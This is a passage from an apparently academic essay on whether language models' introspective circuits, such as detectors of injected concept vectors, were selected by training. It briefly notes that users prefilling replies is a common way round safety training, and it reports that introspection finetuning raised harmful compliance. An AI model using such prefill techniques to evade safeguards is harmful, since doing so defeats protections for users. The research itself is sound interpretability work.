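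Researchers can restart from a checkpoint saved shortly before the circuit forms instead of repeating the whole run, although this cannot detect causes that acted earlier. Restarting this way is especially useful for later training stages, which are usually much shorter than pretraining. If a circuit first appears during preference optimisation, researchers can repeat only that stage with different pairs of replies or a different loss, as those studying introspection in language models have begun to do.

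## A test case: the circuit that detects injected concepts

In a concept injection experiment, researchers alter a language model's activations while it runs and ask the model whether it has noticed anything. Some models can sometimes tell. Researchers have traced a circuit behind this ability in one model and compared the ability across training stages in another, which provides evidence about both its structure and its history.

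### Injecting a "thought"

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran the experiment on Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. The test prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials. It then asked whether the model detected one and, if so, what it was about. On injection trials, a program added the vector to the activations at one layer:

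h_new = h + αv

Here h is the layer's original activations, v is the concept vector, and α is the strength of the injection.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the concept was injected at the best strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. A successful reply had to be coherent and report an injected thought before naming the concept. Otherwise, a model that had already written an out-of-place word could have inferred from its own text that something was wrong. The released Claude models never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Weak injections usually went unreported, and very strong ones dominated the reply. In one failure, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied detecting a thought, then remarked that the ocean was calm.

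Adding a vector for bread makes a model more likely to mention bread, so it is not surprising that the model can name the concept. The "yes" is harder to explain. Lindsey suggests that an anomaly detector responds when activations differ from what is normal in the context. A layer of neurons could do this crudely, with one neuron for each direction in which activations might deviate, but the real mechanism must be more complicated because what is normal depends on the prompt. Training never included injections, so Lindsey concludes that the mechanism "must have developed for some other functional purpose".

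Training included no injections, so the mechanism can't have been selected for detecting them. This doesn't show that it was selected for something else, because it may be a by-product with no purpose of its own.

One possible purpose of the circuit is to recognise words in the model's reply that the model did not write. Users can write the start of a reply themselves, which is a common way to get round a model's safety training. When Lindsey forced an out-of-place word into a reply, the models typically called it an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the matching concept into the activations before that word, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as intended, so it evidently uses its earlier activations to judge whether it intended a word. But the effect was strongest slightly over halfway through the network, and injecting at the layer where the model best detects injected concepts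 did not produce it. The two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms, so the usefulness of recognising inserted words does not explain why the model can detect injected concepts.

### A general push towards "Yes"

An injection might simply make a model more likely to answer "Yes" to any question, in which case there would be no detector to explain. Victor Godet raised this objection after experiments on Mistral-22B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that injections in those experiments shifted the answer to "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" about as much as the answer to the question about injected thoughts. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found the same in Llama-3.1-8B, where the general shift towards "Yes" accounted for the whole effect.

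Other models behave differently. When Lindsey injected the same vectors into Opus 4.1 while asking unrelated questions that it normally answers "no", it did not say "yes" more often. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They injected a concept only while the model processed an earlier exchange, and removed the injection before asking about it. When the prompt included a document on how models might detect such changes, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. The same injections changed answer probabilities on clear factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points.

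However, answers to questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and under some prompts they shifted more than answers to the question about injection. An injection may therefore overturn an uncertain "no" but not a firm one.

Researchers can avoid the problem with a task that has no "Yes" option. Godet found above-chance performance on one such task. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used another in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a prompt, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters named the right position on 44% to 66% of injection trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. These figures overstate typical performance because Zou and colleagues used only the 300 concepts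 that had worked best in preliminary tests. Even so, a general preference for "Yes" would not help a model name the right position.

### Gates and evidence carriers

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues looked for the components that detect injected concepts in Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers. They injected each of 500 concepts at layer 37. The model reported an injection on 38.2% of these trials on average and never on trials without one. The zero rate of false reports applies only to prompts that numbered the trial from 1 to 10, because some other numbers reliably produced false reports. "Trial 30", for example, led the model to report a thought about apples. Detection also varied greatly between concepts, from every trial for garlic to none for silk.

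The researchers first replaced the output of each later layer's neurons with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing layer 45's output reduced detection the most, from 39.0% to 24.2%. Layer 45 was also the only component whose activity significantly raised detection when copied from an injected run into a normal one. Ablating whole layers of attention heads had little effect.

Macar and colleagues looked inside the layers with transcoders, auxiliary networks that use a large set of more interpretable features to approximate what a layer's neurons do. They picked out the 200 features that most favoured "No" over "Yes" and called them gates. In ordinary text, the strongest gate activates just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no". When the prompt asks about injected thoughts, this gate is most active if nothing has been injected, and injecting any concept tends to make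 it less active.

If quiet gates allow the model to report an injection, reactivating them should stop the reports. Returning the gates to their normal levels during injected runs largely did this, cutting detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying their quieter activity into normal runs made the model falsely report an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The 200 features that most favoured "Yes" had no measurable effect in either test. In this model, an injection seems to work mainly by quieting the gates that favour "No", which counts against Godet's explanation here.

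The gates fall quiet because of features in earlier layers, which Macar and colleagues call evidence carriers. A simplified model shows why the circuit needs two stages. Let x be how far an injection moves the activations along some direction, and let

c₁ = max(0, x)

c₂ = max(0, −x)

gate = max(0, 1 − c₁ − c₂)

The gate's activity is 1 when x is 0, and 0.4 when x is 0.6 or −0.6. A single feature of the form max(0, a + bx) can't peak in the middle like this, because it either never falls or never rises as x increases. The circuit therefore needs carriers that each respond to movement in one direction, and a gate that all of them can suppress.

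The real gates have this peaked response. Macar and colleagues also took pairs of well-detected concepts and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, both injections triggered detection, compared with 3.2% for pairs of poorly detected concepts. Two opposite injections couldn't both trigger detection if it required movement one way along a single direction.

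The circuit has hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers. Some are specific to a concept, such as one that responds to geological terms and becomes active when the injected concept is granite. Others respond to interjections or informal changes of tone. Returning 441,000 carriers to their normal levels lowered detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, and ablating the strongest gate's carriers roughly doubled that gate's activity. Copying the carriers' activity from injected runs into normal runs raised detection to only about 10.5%.

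Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett have raised the concern that introspection experiments may be subject to what they call causal bypassing, in which an intervention produces an accurate report by a route that doesn't pass through the state the report describes. For example, injecting "love" could make a model say "I am thinking about love" only because it makes the word more likely. According to Macar and colleagues, Morris and Plunkett consider the detection question the best existing test for this, because a vector for love has no direct link to the idea of an injection. The route through carriers and gates supports their view, since it runs through features that respond to the changed activations, and the model can detect an injection even when it can't name the concept. But none of these features has to represent the fact that the activations were changed. A carrier for interjections may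 suppress the gate only because interjections often come before "yes".

### Another circuit, and the base model

Zou and colleagues object that transcoders only approximate a model and may find features it doesn't use, so they looked for attention heads instead. In each of their three models, they found 32 gate heads that influence whether the model reports a position, and one or two router heads in a later layer that influence which position it reports. When they combined gate heads from an injection at one position with router heads from an injection at another, the model named the router heads' position about 38% to 40% of the time and the gate heads' position at most 5% of the time.

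This differs from the result in Gemma3-27B, where no single head or layer of heads was critical. The task may explain part of the difference, because it requires moving information about position between tokens, which attention heads do. Zou and colleagues also chose their gate heads as a group spread over several layers, whereas Macar and colleagues tested heads individually and one layer at a time. Both studies found a component that controls whether the model reports anything, but in different parts of the network. Anyone making a claim about what training selected has to specify which of these structures they mean. The features in layer 45 are the better candidate for Gemma3-27B's yes-or-no answer.

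In the base version of Gemma3-27B, which has only been pretrained, the peaked response was much weaker in two of the gates that Macar and colleagues examined and absent in a third. Ablating layer 45 had no special effect either. This suggests that later training largely built the gating, but neither test is conclusive. The transcoders came from the finished model, so they could miss a gate that the base model encodes differently. The ablation could not have revealed much because the base model can't tell injected trials from normal ones, so there was no detection for the ablation to disrupt.

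### The stage at which detection appears

The base model reported detecting an injection on 42.3% of normal trials, where nothing was injected, and on about 40% of injected ones. The finished model's rate was similar on injected trials, at about 38%, but zero on normal trials. Later training therefore eliminated the false reports without making the model report more of the real injections.

Google has not released checkpoints from the stages in between, so Macar and colleagues turned to OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published one after each main stage. They scored each checkpoint by its detection rate minus its false-positive rate. A model that can't tell whether a concept was injected scores about zero, and one that reports injections more often when there are none scores below zero. The base model gave many false reports, and the score after supervised finetuning was −11.5 points. After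 direct preference optimisation (DPO) it was +9.8, with almost no false positives. Reinforcement learning came later, so it can't have produced the ability in this model.

These scores depend on the model's outputs, which may not reflect all the information in its activations. In the Qwen model, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into a prediction for the next token. Signs of detection appeared around layer 48 of 64, peaked near layer 60, and mostly faded in the last two or three layers. They suggest that human feedback may have penalised unusual claims, that pretraining may have made such claims unlikely, or that the model may default to "no" on unfamiliar questions, but they tested none of these explanations. Refusal behaviour that models learn after pretraining also masks part of the ability. OLMo may have had a similar hidden signal before DPO, in which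 case DPO would have made the ability visible without creating it.

### What DPO needs in order to work

Macar and colleagues also retrained OLMo under different conditions, starting from the checkpoint after supervised finetuning. Each run made one pass over the same 5,000 preference pairs and adjusted a small set of added weights.

| Training | Detection minus false positives (points) |
|---|---|
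| None (starting checkpoint) | −11.5 |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the reference model | +12.8 |
| A different contrastive loss | +14.3 |
| DPO with preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Supervised finetuning on preferred replies | −13.5 |
| Supervised finetuning on rejected replies | −16.2 |

The gradient of the DPO loss helps to explain these differences. For one pair, the push on the weights is

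β σ(−βm) × [∇log p(preferred) − ∇log p(rejected)]

p is the probability the network assigns to a reply, and m measures how much more the network favours the preferred reply than the reference model does. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β helps set the size of the push. At the start of training m is 0, so σ is ½.

The subtraction largely cancels what the two replies share, such as fluent English, and leaves their differences. Supervised finetuning on the preferred replies has no subtraction, so it strengthens whatever those replies contain. Shuffling the preference labels keeps the texts and the form of the loss but makes each difference equally likely to push training in either direction, so consistent preferences average out.

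The comparison between standard and shuffled DPO is the most informative. It shows that contrast alone is not enough. Something the preferred replies consistently do better than the rejected ones must also matter. The reversed run is consistent with this, although training a model to prefer worse replies could also have damaged it in other ways.

The useful difference appears in more than one subject. Macar and colleagues divided the pairs into eight domains, including mathematics, code, science and safety. Leaving out any one domain still gave a score between +8.3 and +14.2, and training on one domain alone gave between +3.8 and +14.9. They conclude that every domain was sufficient and none was necessary. "Sufficient" is a strong word for the safety data, which scored lowest, at +3.8 with an error of 2.7. Mathematics alone gave +7.8 and code alone gave +8.3, though neither has an obvious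 connection to injected thoughts.

These retraining experiments are good, but they measured a behaviour rather than a circuit. Macar and colleagues traced the gates in Gemma but compared the full sequence of training stages in OLMo, where nobody has reported finding the gates. When they applied DPO to Gemma's base model, the best score was only +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's finished version. Most of Gemma's ability must therefore come from something in Google's training that this short run did not reproduce. Macar and colleagues say they did not identify what causes the change. The claim that DPO built the gates is inferred from two models and could be wrong for either.

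### Selected for detecting disturbed states?

One hypothesis is that training selected the circuit because it detected disturbances in the network's own internal states. If so, the circuit would be a self-monitor by its selection history (the etiological sense of function) as well as by its present causal role.

This hypothesis does not easily meet the benefit condition. No reported part of Gemma's or OLMo's training rewarded detecting injections, and the preference pairs consist of ordinary prompts and replies. For the hypothesis to hold, detecting some natural disturbance must have improved the model's performance during training.

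Evidence carriers might have formed in pretraining to detect surprising text. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have studied what Macar and colleagues call probability matching. If researchers add "bread" to a model's activations, the model may assign a low probability to a prompt unrelated to bread and then report the mismatch. Lederman and Mahowald found evidence that this accounts for some of the behaviour but not all of it. Lindsey points out that tracking how likely the text is helps a model predict what comes next, so pretraining could have selected evidence carriers for this purpose. Their response to injections would then be a by-product.

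In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested whether models distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. In one condition they injected a concept. In another they changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with the concept and wanted to relate everything to it. When the only choices were "injection" and "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often called the altered prompts injections. Given a third option for manipulated text, they still could not reliably tell injections from altered prompts, and neither could Gemma-3-27B. Similarly, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that their model detected injections about as well when they falsely told it that they had finetuned its weights as when they described the method correctly.

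Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. They accept that a real monitor could detect an unusual state without identifying its source, so the result doesn't rule out monitoring.

It does create a serious problem for the specificity condition. In ordinary training, a network's activations at each step depend only on its weights and the text, so an unusual state is always the result of the text. "My state is unusual" and "this text puts me in an unusual state" are therefore true on exactly the same examples, and no record of such training could show which of the two the circuit was selected to detect.

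The uneven detection rates are a further difficulty, because a general detector of disturbances should not catch garlic every time and miss silk every time. Zou and colleagues compared concepts that their models located well with others they located poorly. The size of the main change reaching the gate heads differed by only 8% to 22%, but the heads responded to that change 1.2 to 1.8 times as strongly for the well-located concepts. The heads thus seem tuned to certain directions. Selection can produce a patchy detector, but proponents of this hypothesis should be able to explain why training would have favoured those directions.

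### Selected for a default "No"?

A second hypothesis is that training selected the gates for denying things by default and stopping the denial when there was evidence against it. An injected concept would then stop the denial by activating features that normally serve as such evidence. Detecting injections would be a by-product of a circuit that formed for answering questions.

This hypothesis fits the evidence better, because the gates respond to "no" in ordinary text and the main change between the base and finished versions of Gemma was that the model stopped saying "yes" without reason. It also explains why evidence carriers include features for interjections, and why injections in the Qwen model reversed uncertain answers but not firm ones.

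The benefit is plausible, since human raters would presumably prefer replies that reject false premises. A model that always answered "no" would be wrong whenever the truth was "yes", so training could also have rewarded the carriers' ability to suppress the gates. Nobody has measured either benefit. Because code or mathematics alone was enough in OLMo, training on either would also have to reward denial, perhaps by favouring replies that avoid saying a faulty program works.

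The results from Lindsey's control questions pose a problem for this hypothesis. If the gates produce denials in general, injections should have made Opus 4.1 say "yes" to unrelated questions too, and they didn't. However, other mechanisms may also produce a "no" when the question concerns well-known facts, so suppressing the gates wouldn't be enough to change the answer. An easy check would be to record the gates' activity in Gemma while it answers such questions. If the gates are inactive, they are more specialised than this hypothesis suggests.

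Even if the gates produce denials, the specificity condition requires evidence that training selected them for that effect. Preferred replies may also be more careful, more accurate or less excitable than rejected ones. A feature that favours "No" could have grown because it made replies less excitable, with its effect on yes-or-no questions as a by-product.

### A by-product of preference training?

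It is also possible that the gating itself had no benefit. Preference training changes many weights at once. An update that makes a model better at telling good replies from bad ones could alter how later layers respond to unusual activations, because the same weights affect both.

The breadth of the OLMo results supports this. Two different kinds of contrastive loss worked, as did training on almost any domain, and a single pass through 5,000 pairs was enough. It would be surprising if all these runs had rewarded a specialised denial circuit, whereas a side effect of preference training in general should appear this widely.

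The shuffled run limits this argument. It used the same texts and the same loss but did not produce detection, so the side effect must come from some property that preferred replies consistently have. If that property were a readiness to say "no" without evidence, the by-product hypothesis would become the default-denial hypothesis. The by-product hypothesis is currently compatible with too many results, and it can't be tested until someone specifies what training was selecting for when it produced the gates.

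Whichever account of the gates is right, the ability to report injected concepts is almost certainly a by-product in these models. Default denial is the most likely function of Gemma's gates, but the only evidence that bears directly on causation comes from retraining OLMo, and that evidence is about the behaviour, not the gates. There is no direct evidence about persistence, because nobody has tested whether OLMo's reinforcement learning stage helped preserve the ability or simply didn't affect it.

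### Experiments that would decide

The most urgent step is to gather both halves of the evidence in one model. Researchers could look for gates in OLMo's published checkpoints, then repeat the DPO stage, saving the network every few steps. If the default denial hypothesis is right, a general tendency to answer "no" should grow along with the gates. If injections quieten the gates as soon as the gates form, the carriers probably formed during pretraining.

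To measure benefit, researchers could intervene on the gates partway through DPO and record the preference loss on new pairs. Turning the gates off would show whether their activity helps. Fixing them at their average level would show whether it helps for them to respond to evidence:

- If turning them off raises the loss but fixing them does not, training is rewarding denial without rewarding the carriers' ability to lift it.
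- If fixing them raises the loss mainly on questions whose right answer is "yes", that supports a default denial that gives way to evidence.
- If fixing them raises the loss mainly where the text is strange or contradictory, training is rewarding something closer to anomaly detection.
- If neither change affects the loss at any point while the gates are growing, they are probably a by-product.

Researchers could then test causation by retraining the model without the pairs in which the preferred reply denies or corrects something that the rejected reply accepts. A control run would remove a matched random set of pairs instead. If the default-denial hypothesis is right, the targeted removal should produce weaker gates and more false reports than the control. Influence methods could help choose which pairs to remove.

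A persistence test could start from the DPO checkpoint and run reinforcement learning with and without the rewards that favour justified denials.

None of this would show whether the circuit was selected for detecting disturbed states or for detecting the text that disturbs them, because the two always occur together in ordinary training. Telling them apart requires a training run in which something other than the text disturbs the activations, as happens when developers finetune models to detect injections.

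Most of these experiments are feasible because each DPO run needs only a single pass over 5,000 pairs. The main obstacle is the transcoders, since training reliable ones from scratch takes a lot of computing power. Macar and colleagues worked on Gemma largely because it already had public transcoders. Until someone trains them for OLMo, researchers could start by ablating each layer's neurons before and after DPO, a cruder test that doesn't need transcoders.

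## Self-monitoring that was trained directly or built from older parts

Researchers can only infer why Gemma3-27B's gates and evidence carriers formed, but other models have better-documented training histories. Some researchers have finetuned models to report on their internal states. Others have compared a base model with a later-trained version of it and found that older parts had taken on new roles.

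### Finetuning models to detect injections

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) finetuned seven models to report injected concepts. They computed vectors for 500 concepts much as Lindsey had, and added them at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. Half of the detection examples contained an injected concept that the model had to name. In another quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. The rest contained either a random vector of matching size or no injection. The training data also included an equal amount of ordinary instruction data to preserve the models' other abilities.

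On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before finetuning, and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3% of injections. No model reported an injection when there was none.

In this case we know that training rewarded reports of injected concepts. It did not reward reports of every disturbance, because random vectors counted as negative examples. After finetuning, Gemma 2 9B correctly rejected random vectors 94% of the time.

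But all the positive examples came from one recipe for computing concept vectors. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa tried ten other recipes, detection depended on the new vectors' cosine similarity to the old ones, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Vectors with a similarity of 0.86 triggered detection 91% of the time, and vectors with a similarity of 0.29 only 1%. Training had never required the model to distinguish "someone has injected a concept" from "someone has added a vector of this kind". The low-similarity vectors may also have represented their concepts poorly, so the test doesn't fully separate these explanations either.

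Finetuning had other effects that no training example rewarded. Gemma 2 9B's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Even without an injection, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1% before finetuning. Detecting an injection didn't help the models resist it. In all five models tested, vectors that promote a wrong answer succeeded more often after finetuning, by 4 to 25 percentage points. This was partly because strong injections often made the original models incoherent, while the finetuned ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

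### A known objective and an uncertain target

A model can describe itself correctly without inspecting itself. Lindsey gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer because training taught it to. This problem can remain even when training rewards accurate reports about a changing internal state, because the model can learn to track something correlated with the state instead of the state itself.

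Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, finetuned Llama-3.2-1B to report simple internal signals on ordinary text, such as the activation of one neuron at one token. The reports were accurate on new text. The researchers then overwrote the neuron's activation while the model ran, to test whether the reports would change with it. For some neurons in early layers, the reports followed the new values, with correlations as high as 0.86. For neurons in late layers, the reports matched the new values no better than chance unless the token was at the very end of the text. The model had apparently learned to estimate the activation from other cues, which is the causal bypassing that Morris and Plunkett warned about. This could happen because using a cue that closely tracks the activation gives most of the reduction in loss that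 reading the neuron would.

Tang and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss, for which a program replaces the activation with a random value v and compares the model's report with v. Nothing in the text predicts v, so only a route that runs through the neuron can lower this part of the loss. The change removed most of the bypass and slightly improved reports on natural activations, with the largest gains on unfamiliar text such as Bengali. The ability did not carry over to neurons or layers absent from training.

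Even with this better objective, a model could read inserted values directly and still rely partly on cues for natural ones. The inserted neuron values ranged up to ten times beyond the natural extremes, and some attention heads attended to the neuron's position only when a large inserted value was present. The heads that carried natural values overlapped with, but were not identical to, those that carried inserted ones.

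The same problem affects training for honest uncertainty. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes R-tuning, which finds the questions a model gets wrong and finetunes it to answer them with "I don't know". This is the closest real counterpart to the imaginary error-trained network, because the target reply depends on the model's own errors. But models presumably fail more often on obscure subjects, so a circuit that responds to rare names would earn much of the same reward. Questions the model gets right about obscure people and wrong about famous ones would help distinguish this circuit from one that tracks the model's errors.

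Researchers have also trained models to describe habits they picked up in earlier finetuning. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports that this generalises widely, but leaves open whether the models have privileged access to facts about themselves, meaning facts they could not derive from their training data.

### Testing the methods on known histories

Researchers could use these finetuned models to test the methods for reconstructing a circuit's history. They would save frequent checkpoints during finetuning, apply each method as if they did not know the objective, and compare the result with what the training rewarded.

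For the injection detectors, the injection examples should have much higher influence scores than the ordinary instruction data. Retraining without the injection examples should prevent the detectors from forming, while removing the same amount of instruction data should not. A sound method should also classify the rise in harmful compliance as a by-product.

The neuron-reporting models provide a harder test. For the version trained only on natural activations, a method should find a pressure towards accurate reports but leave open whether training favoured reading the neuron or estimating its value. For the version trained with inserted values, it should find a pressure towards reading the neuron. A method that gives the same confident answer for both is probably relying on what the finished circuit appears to do.

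A method that passes these tests could still fail on a circuit from pretraining, because the finetuning runs are short and have few objectives, while pretraining combines a vast number of overlapping pressures. But a method that can't recover a pressure that researchers introduced themselves is unlikely to explain Gemma's gates.

### Predicting the first word of a reply

A model can also learn to answer questions about itself without being trained on them. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, finetuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions so that the first or second word of its reply would be one of 50 randomly generated labels. They then asked it questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", which had not appeared in its training. The model learned to give the right labels. They restricted its output to the 50 labels, so a random guess would be right about 2% of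 the time.

This result doesn't require a monitoring circuit. Suppose finetuning linked a question about camping to the label "violet". When the researchers ask what the first word of the reply will be, the camping question is in the prompt again, so the same link produces "violet", which is the correct prediction. Naphade and colleagues give much the same explanation, that the model learns to associate the prompt with its answer and reuses the association for the introspective question.

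If one model learned labels for both positions, the word "second" would also have to select the right label, but this wouldn't require access to an internal state either. One control would be to ask the model which word goes with the camping question, or what another assistant's first word would be. If the model says "violet" just as often, it is not reporting anything specific to itself. On this account, training selected the link because it produced the label, and the ability to predict the label is a by-product.

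Naphade and colleagues also compared several larger models on self-prediction tasks. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it. This is weak evidence for a monitor, because a model that starts to answer the underlying question has a good guide to its own answer that other models lack.

### Recognising familiar names

The best-known candidate for a co-opted self-monitor is a pair of features that distinguish names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found them with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. They counted a player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active mainly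 on known names and another mainly on unknown ones, including the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

The autoencoders came from the base model, but the features also affected the chat model. Adding the unknown-name feature made the chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. Google's report on Gemma 2 states that the finetuning data included examples that encouraged refusals in order to reduce false answers. The features were thus already present when finetuning encouraged refusals, and Ferrando and colleagues suggest that finetuning repurposed them.

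The same study also found a possible original role for these features. When the model completes a factual sentence, certain attention heads fetch information from the name, and these heads attend less to unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known names. In pretraining, this might have lowered the loss by keeping the model from relying on facts it had not stored. Testing this would require suppressing the features at early checkpoints and measuring the loss on text about unfamiliar people.

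The evidence for the later role is weaker than it first appeared. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, point out that Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as large as the model's normal activations. Che and Li confirmed that this raises refusals on unknown entities, from 33% to 79%. But when they set the unknown-name feature to a high value within its natural range, refusals rose by only 1.5 points, which could have been chance.

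Che and Li then swapped feature values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. Giving a known-entity question its partner's value for the unknown-name feature reproduced only 12% of the normal difference in refusals, and the reverse swap removed only 7%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero.

This doesn't rule out co-option, because the chat model may use a broader representation of familiarity than a single feature can capture. In Gemma, Che and Li also tested the average difference between activations on known and unknown names. Changing an unknown name's value along this direction to match a known name's removed 61% of the difference in refusals. Che and Li edited only one token at one layer. Ferrando and colleagues had also stopped every part of the model from writing to the unknown-name direction, which greatly reduced refusals. An edit at one place could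 therefore have a small effect even if editing many places would have a larger one.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports similar results in a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. Moving activations along a familiarity direction could raise refusals to 100% for famous athletes or lower them to zero for unknown and invented ones. Among famous athletes, the model refused more often for those it represented as less familiar. Among unknown ones, familiarity did not predict which questions it refused, but a separate direction in later layers did. If finetuning connected an older familiarity signal to a refusal mechanism, the familiarity direction may be that signal and the later direction may be part of that mechanism. However, Che and Li's objection about unnatural values can also be raised against the steering results.

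### Backtracking and reasoning cues

Reasoning models write out long solutions, and sometimes they write "Wait" partway through and try another approach. This backtracking might depend on a circuit that monitors whether the solution is going wrong. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared a reasoning model based on Llama-3.1-8B with the original base model. Developers had made the reasoning model by finetuning the base model on solutions written by a stronger model, which is a form of distillation.

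Ward and colleagues ran a base model and a reasoning model on the same written solutions. For each model, they averaged the activations from 8 to 13 tokens before a backtracking sentence and subtracted the overall average. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model increased backtracking about as much as adding the reasoning model's own direction. Neither direction made the base model backtrack.

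The base model therefore represented something that the reasoning model later responded to by backtracking. This was more than the word "wait", because the base model's direction did not directly raise the probability of such words. Ward and colleagues, who studied only one reasoning model, could not identify what it was. The direction was active throughout the text, sometimes with no backtracking nearby, and backtracking also occurred when the direction was inactive. It might represent doubt about the solution, but it might equally mark a point where written arguments often change approach.

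How much later training reuses a base model's abilities seems to depend on the kind of training. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. They sorted the sentences in each model's solutions into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result, and for each type found a vector that induced it in the base model. The reasoning model decided only when to apply each vector. This closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models when the reasoning models were trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% when they were distilled.

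Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation adds new ones. The backtracking model was distilled, so it may combine an old representation with a largely new mechanism that responds to it. The 76% figure may overstate reuse, because Venhoff and colleagues optimised the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's next tokens. Such a vector could produce a behaviour through a mechanism the base model doesn't normally use.

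Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested where one reused link came from by changing the training data. When they made the base model Olmo-3-7B start its reply with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", its accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. In their own reinforcement learning run, the probability of this opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65.

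In the model's midtraining data, 83% of the artificial reasoning examples began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced the word with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample and repeated midtraining from the same checkpoint, with the same seed and data order. Starting with "Chicken" then gave an accuracy of 37.2%, compared with 2.4% after training on the unedited sample. Starting with "Okay" still worked, at 38.3%, perhaps because the model had learned that link before midtraining.

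This is better evidence of a change in role than steering alone. Midtraining can link an opening word to careful reasoning because the link helps predict text. Reinforcement learning then makes such an opening more common because the solutions that follow it earn more reward. Applying reinforcement learning to the edited model would show whether "Chicken" becomes more common in the same way.

### One function by origin, another by maintenance

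Even a monitor trained with an explicit objective may reuse older parts. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that later layers of a finetuned Gemma 2 9B gradually rotate the effects of different injected vectors towards one shared direction, and this direction leads the model to report an injection. The base model transforms injected vectors in a similarly predictable way, but the direction it produces does not trigger a report in the finetuned model. They conclude that finetuning redirected an existing transformation.

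A two-part version of the earlier model of an induction circuit illustrates what happens to the older part. Let u be the strength of a detector from pretraining and w the strength of its connection to a new behaviour, such as refusing to answer. Suppose finetuning rewards the behaviour when the product of the two is 1:

L = ½(1 − uw)²

The push on the connection w is (1 − uw)u, and the push on the detector u is (1 − uw)w. If finetuning starts with u = 1 and w = 0, the push on w is 1 and the push on u is 0, so the connection has to form before the detector can strengthen. With very small steps, u ends at about 1.27 and w at about 0.79. If u starts at 5 instead, it grows by less than 0.1%.

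Learning can be very slow when the precursor is missing, as with the parts of an induction circuit. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a model that saw only error-free mathematical solutions in pretraining. It did not learn to correct errors, and post-training was too late to teach it.

*H-Neurons* (2025) identifies neurons whose activity predicts that a model will give a false answer. Classifiers built on the finetuned models also worked on the base models, and instruction tuning had barely changed the neurons' weights. This is good evidence that the neurons acquired the relevant information in pretraining. It does not show that any pressure maintained them, or whether finetuning gave them a new role, because a strong detector can be co-opted with almost no change to itself while training builds its connections.

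A claim about the function of a co-opted circuit has to specify which part of the circuit it covers, as well as which stage of training. If Ferrando and colleagues are right, the familiarity features may have formed because they helped the model predict facts about people it had learned about. The connection from those features to refusal formed because finetuning rewarded refusals. Refusal is a function of the features by maintenance only if that reward also helped to keep them. To test this, researchers could continue finetuning with and without the refusal examples, keep the ordinary factual text in both runs, and see whether the features weaken only in the run without those examples.

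What counts as an error can depend on which of the two functions the feature has. Suppose a model has memorised a widely repeated mistake about a famous actor's birthplace, and its known-name feature is active when a user asks where the actor was born. The feature has worked correctly if its function is to indicate that the model has stored facts about a person, but it has failed if later training kept it because it prevented false answers.
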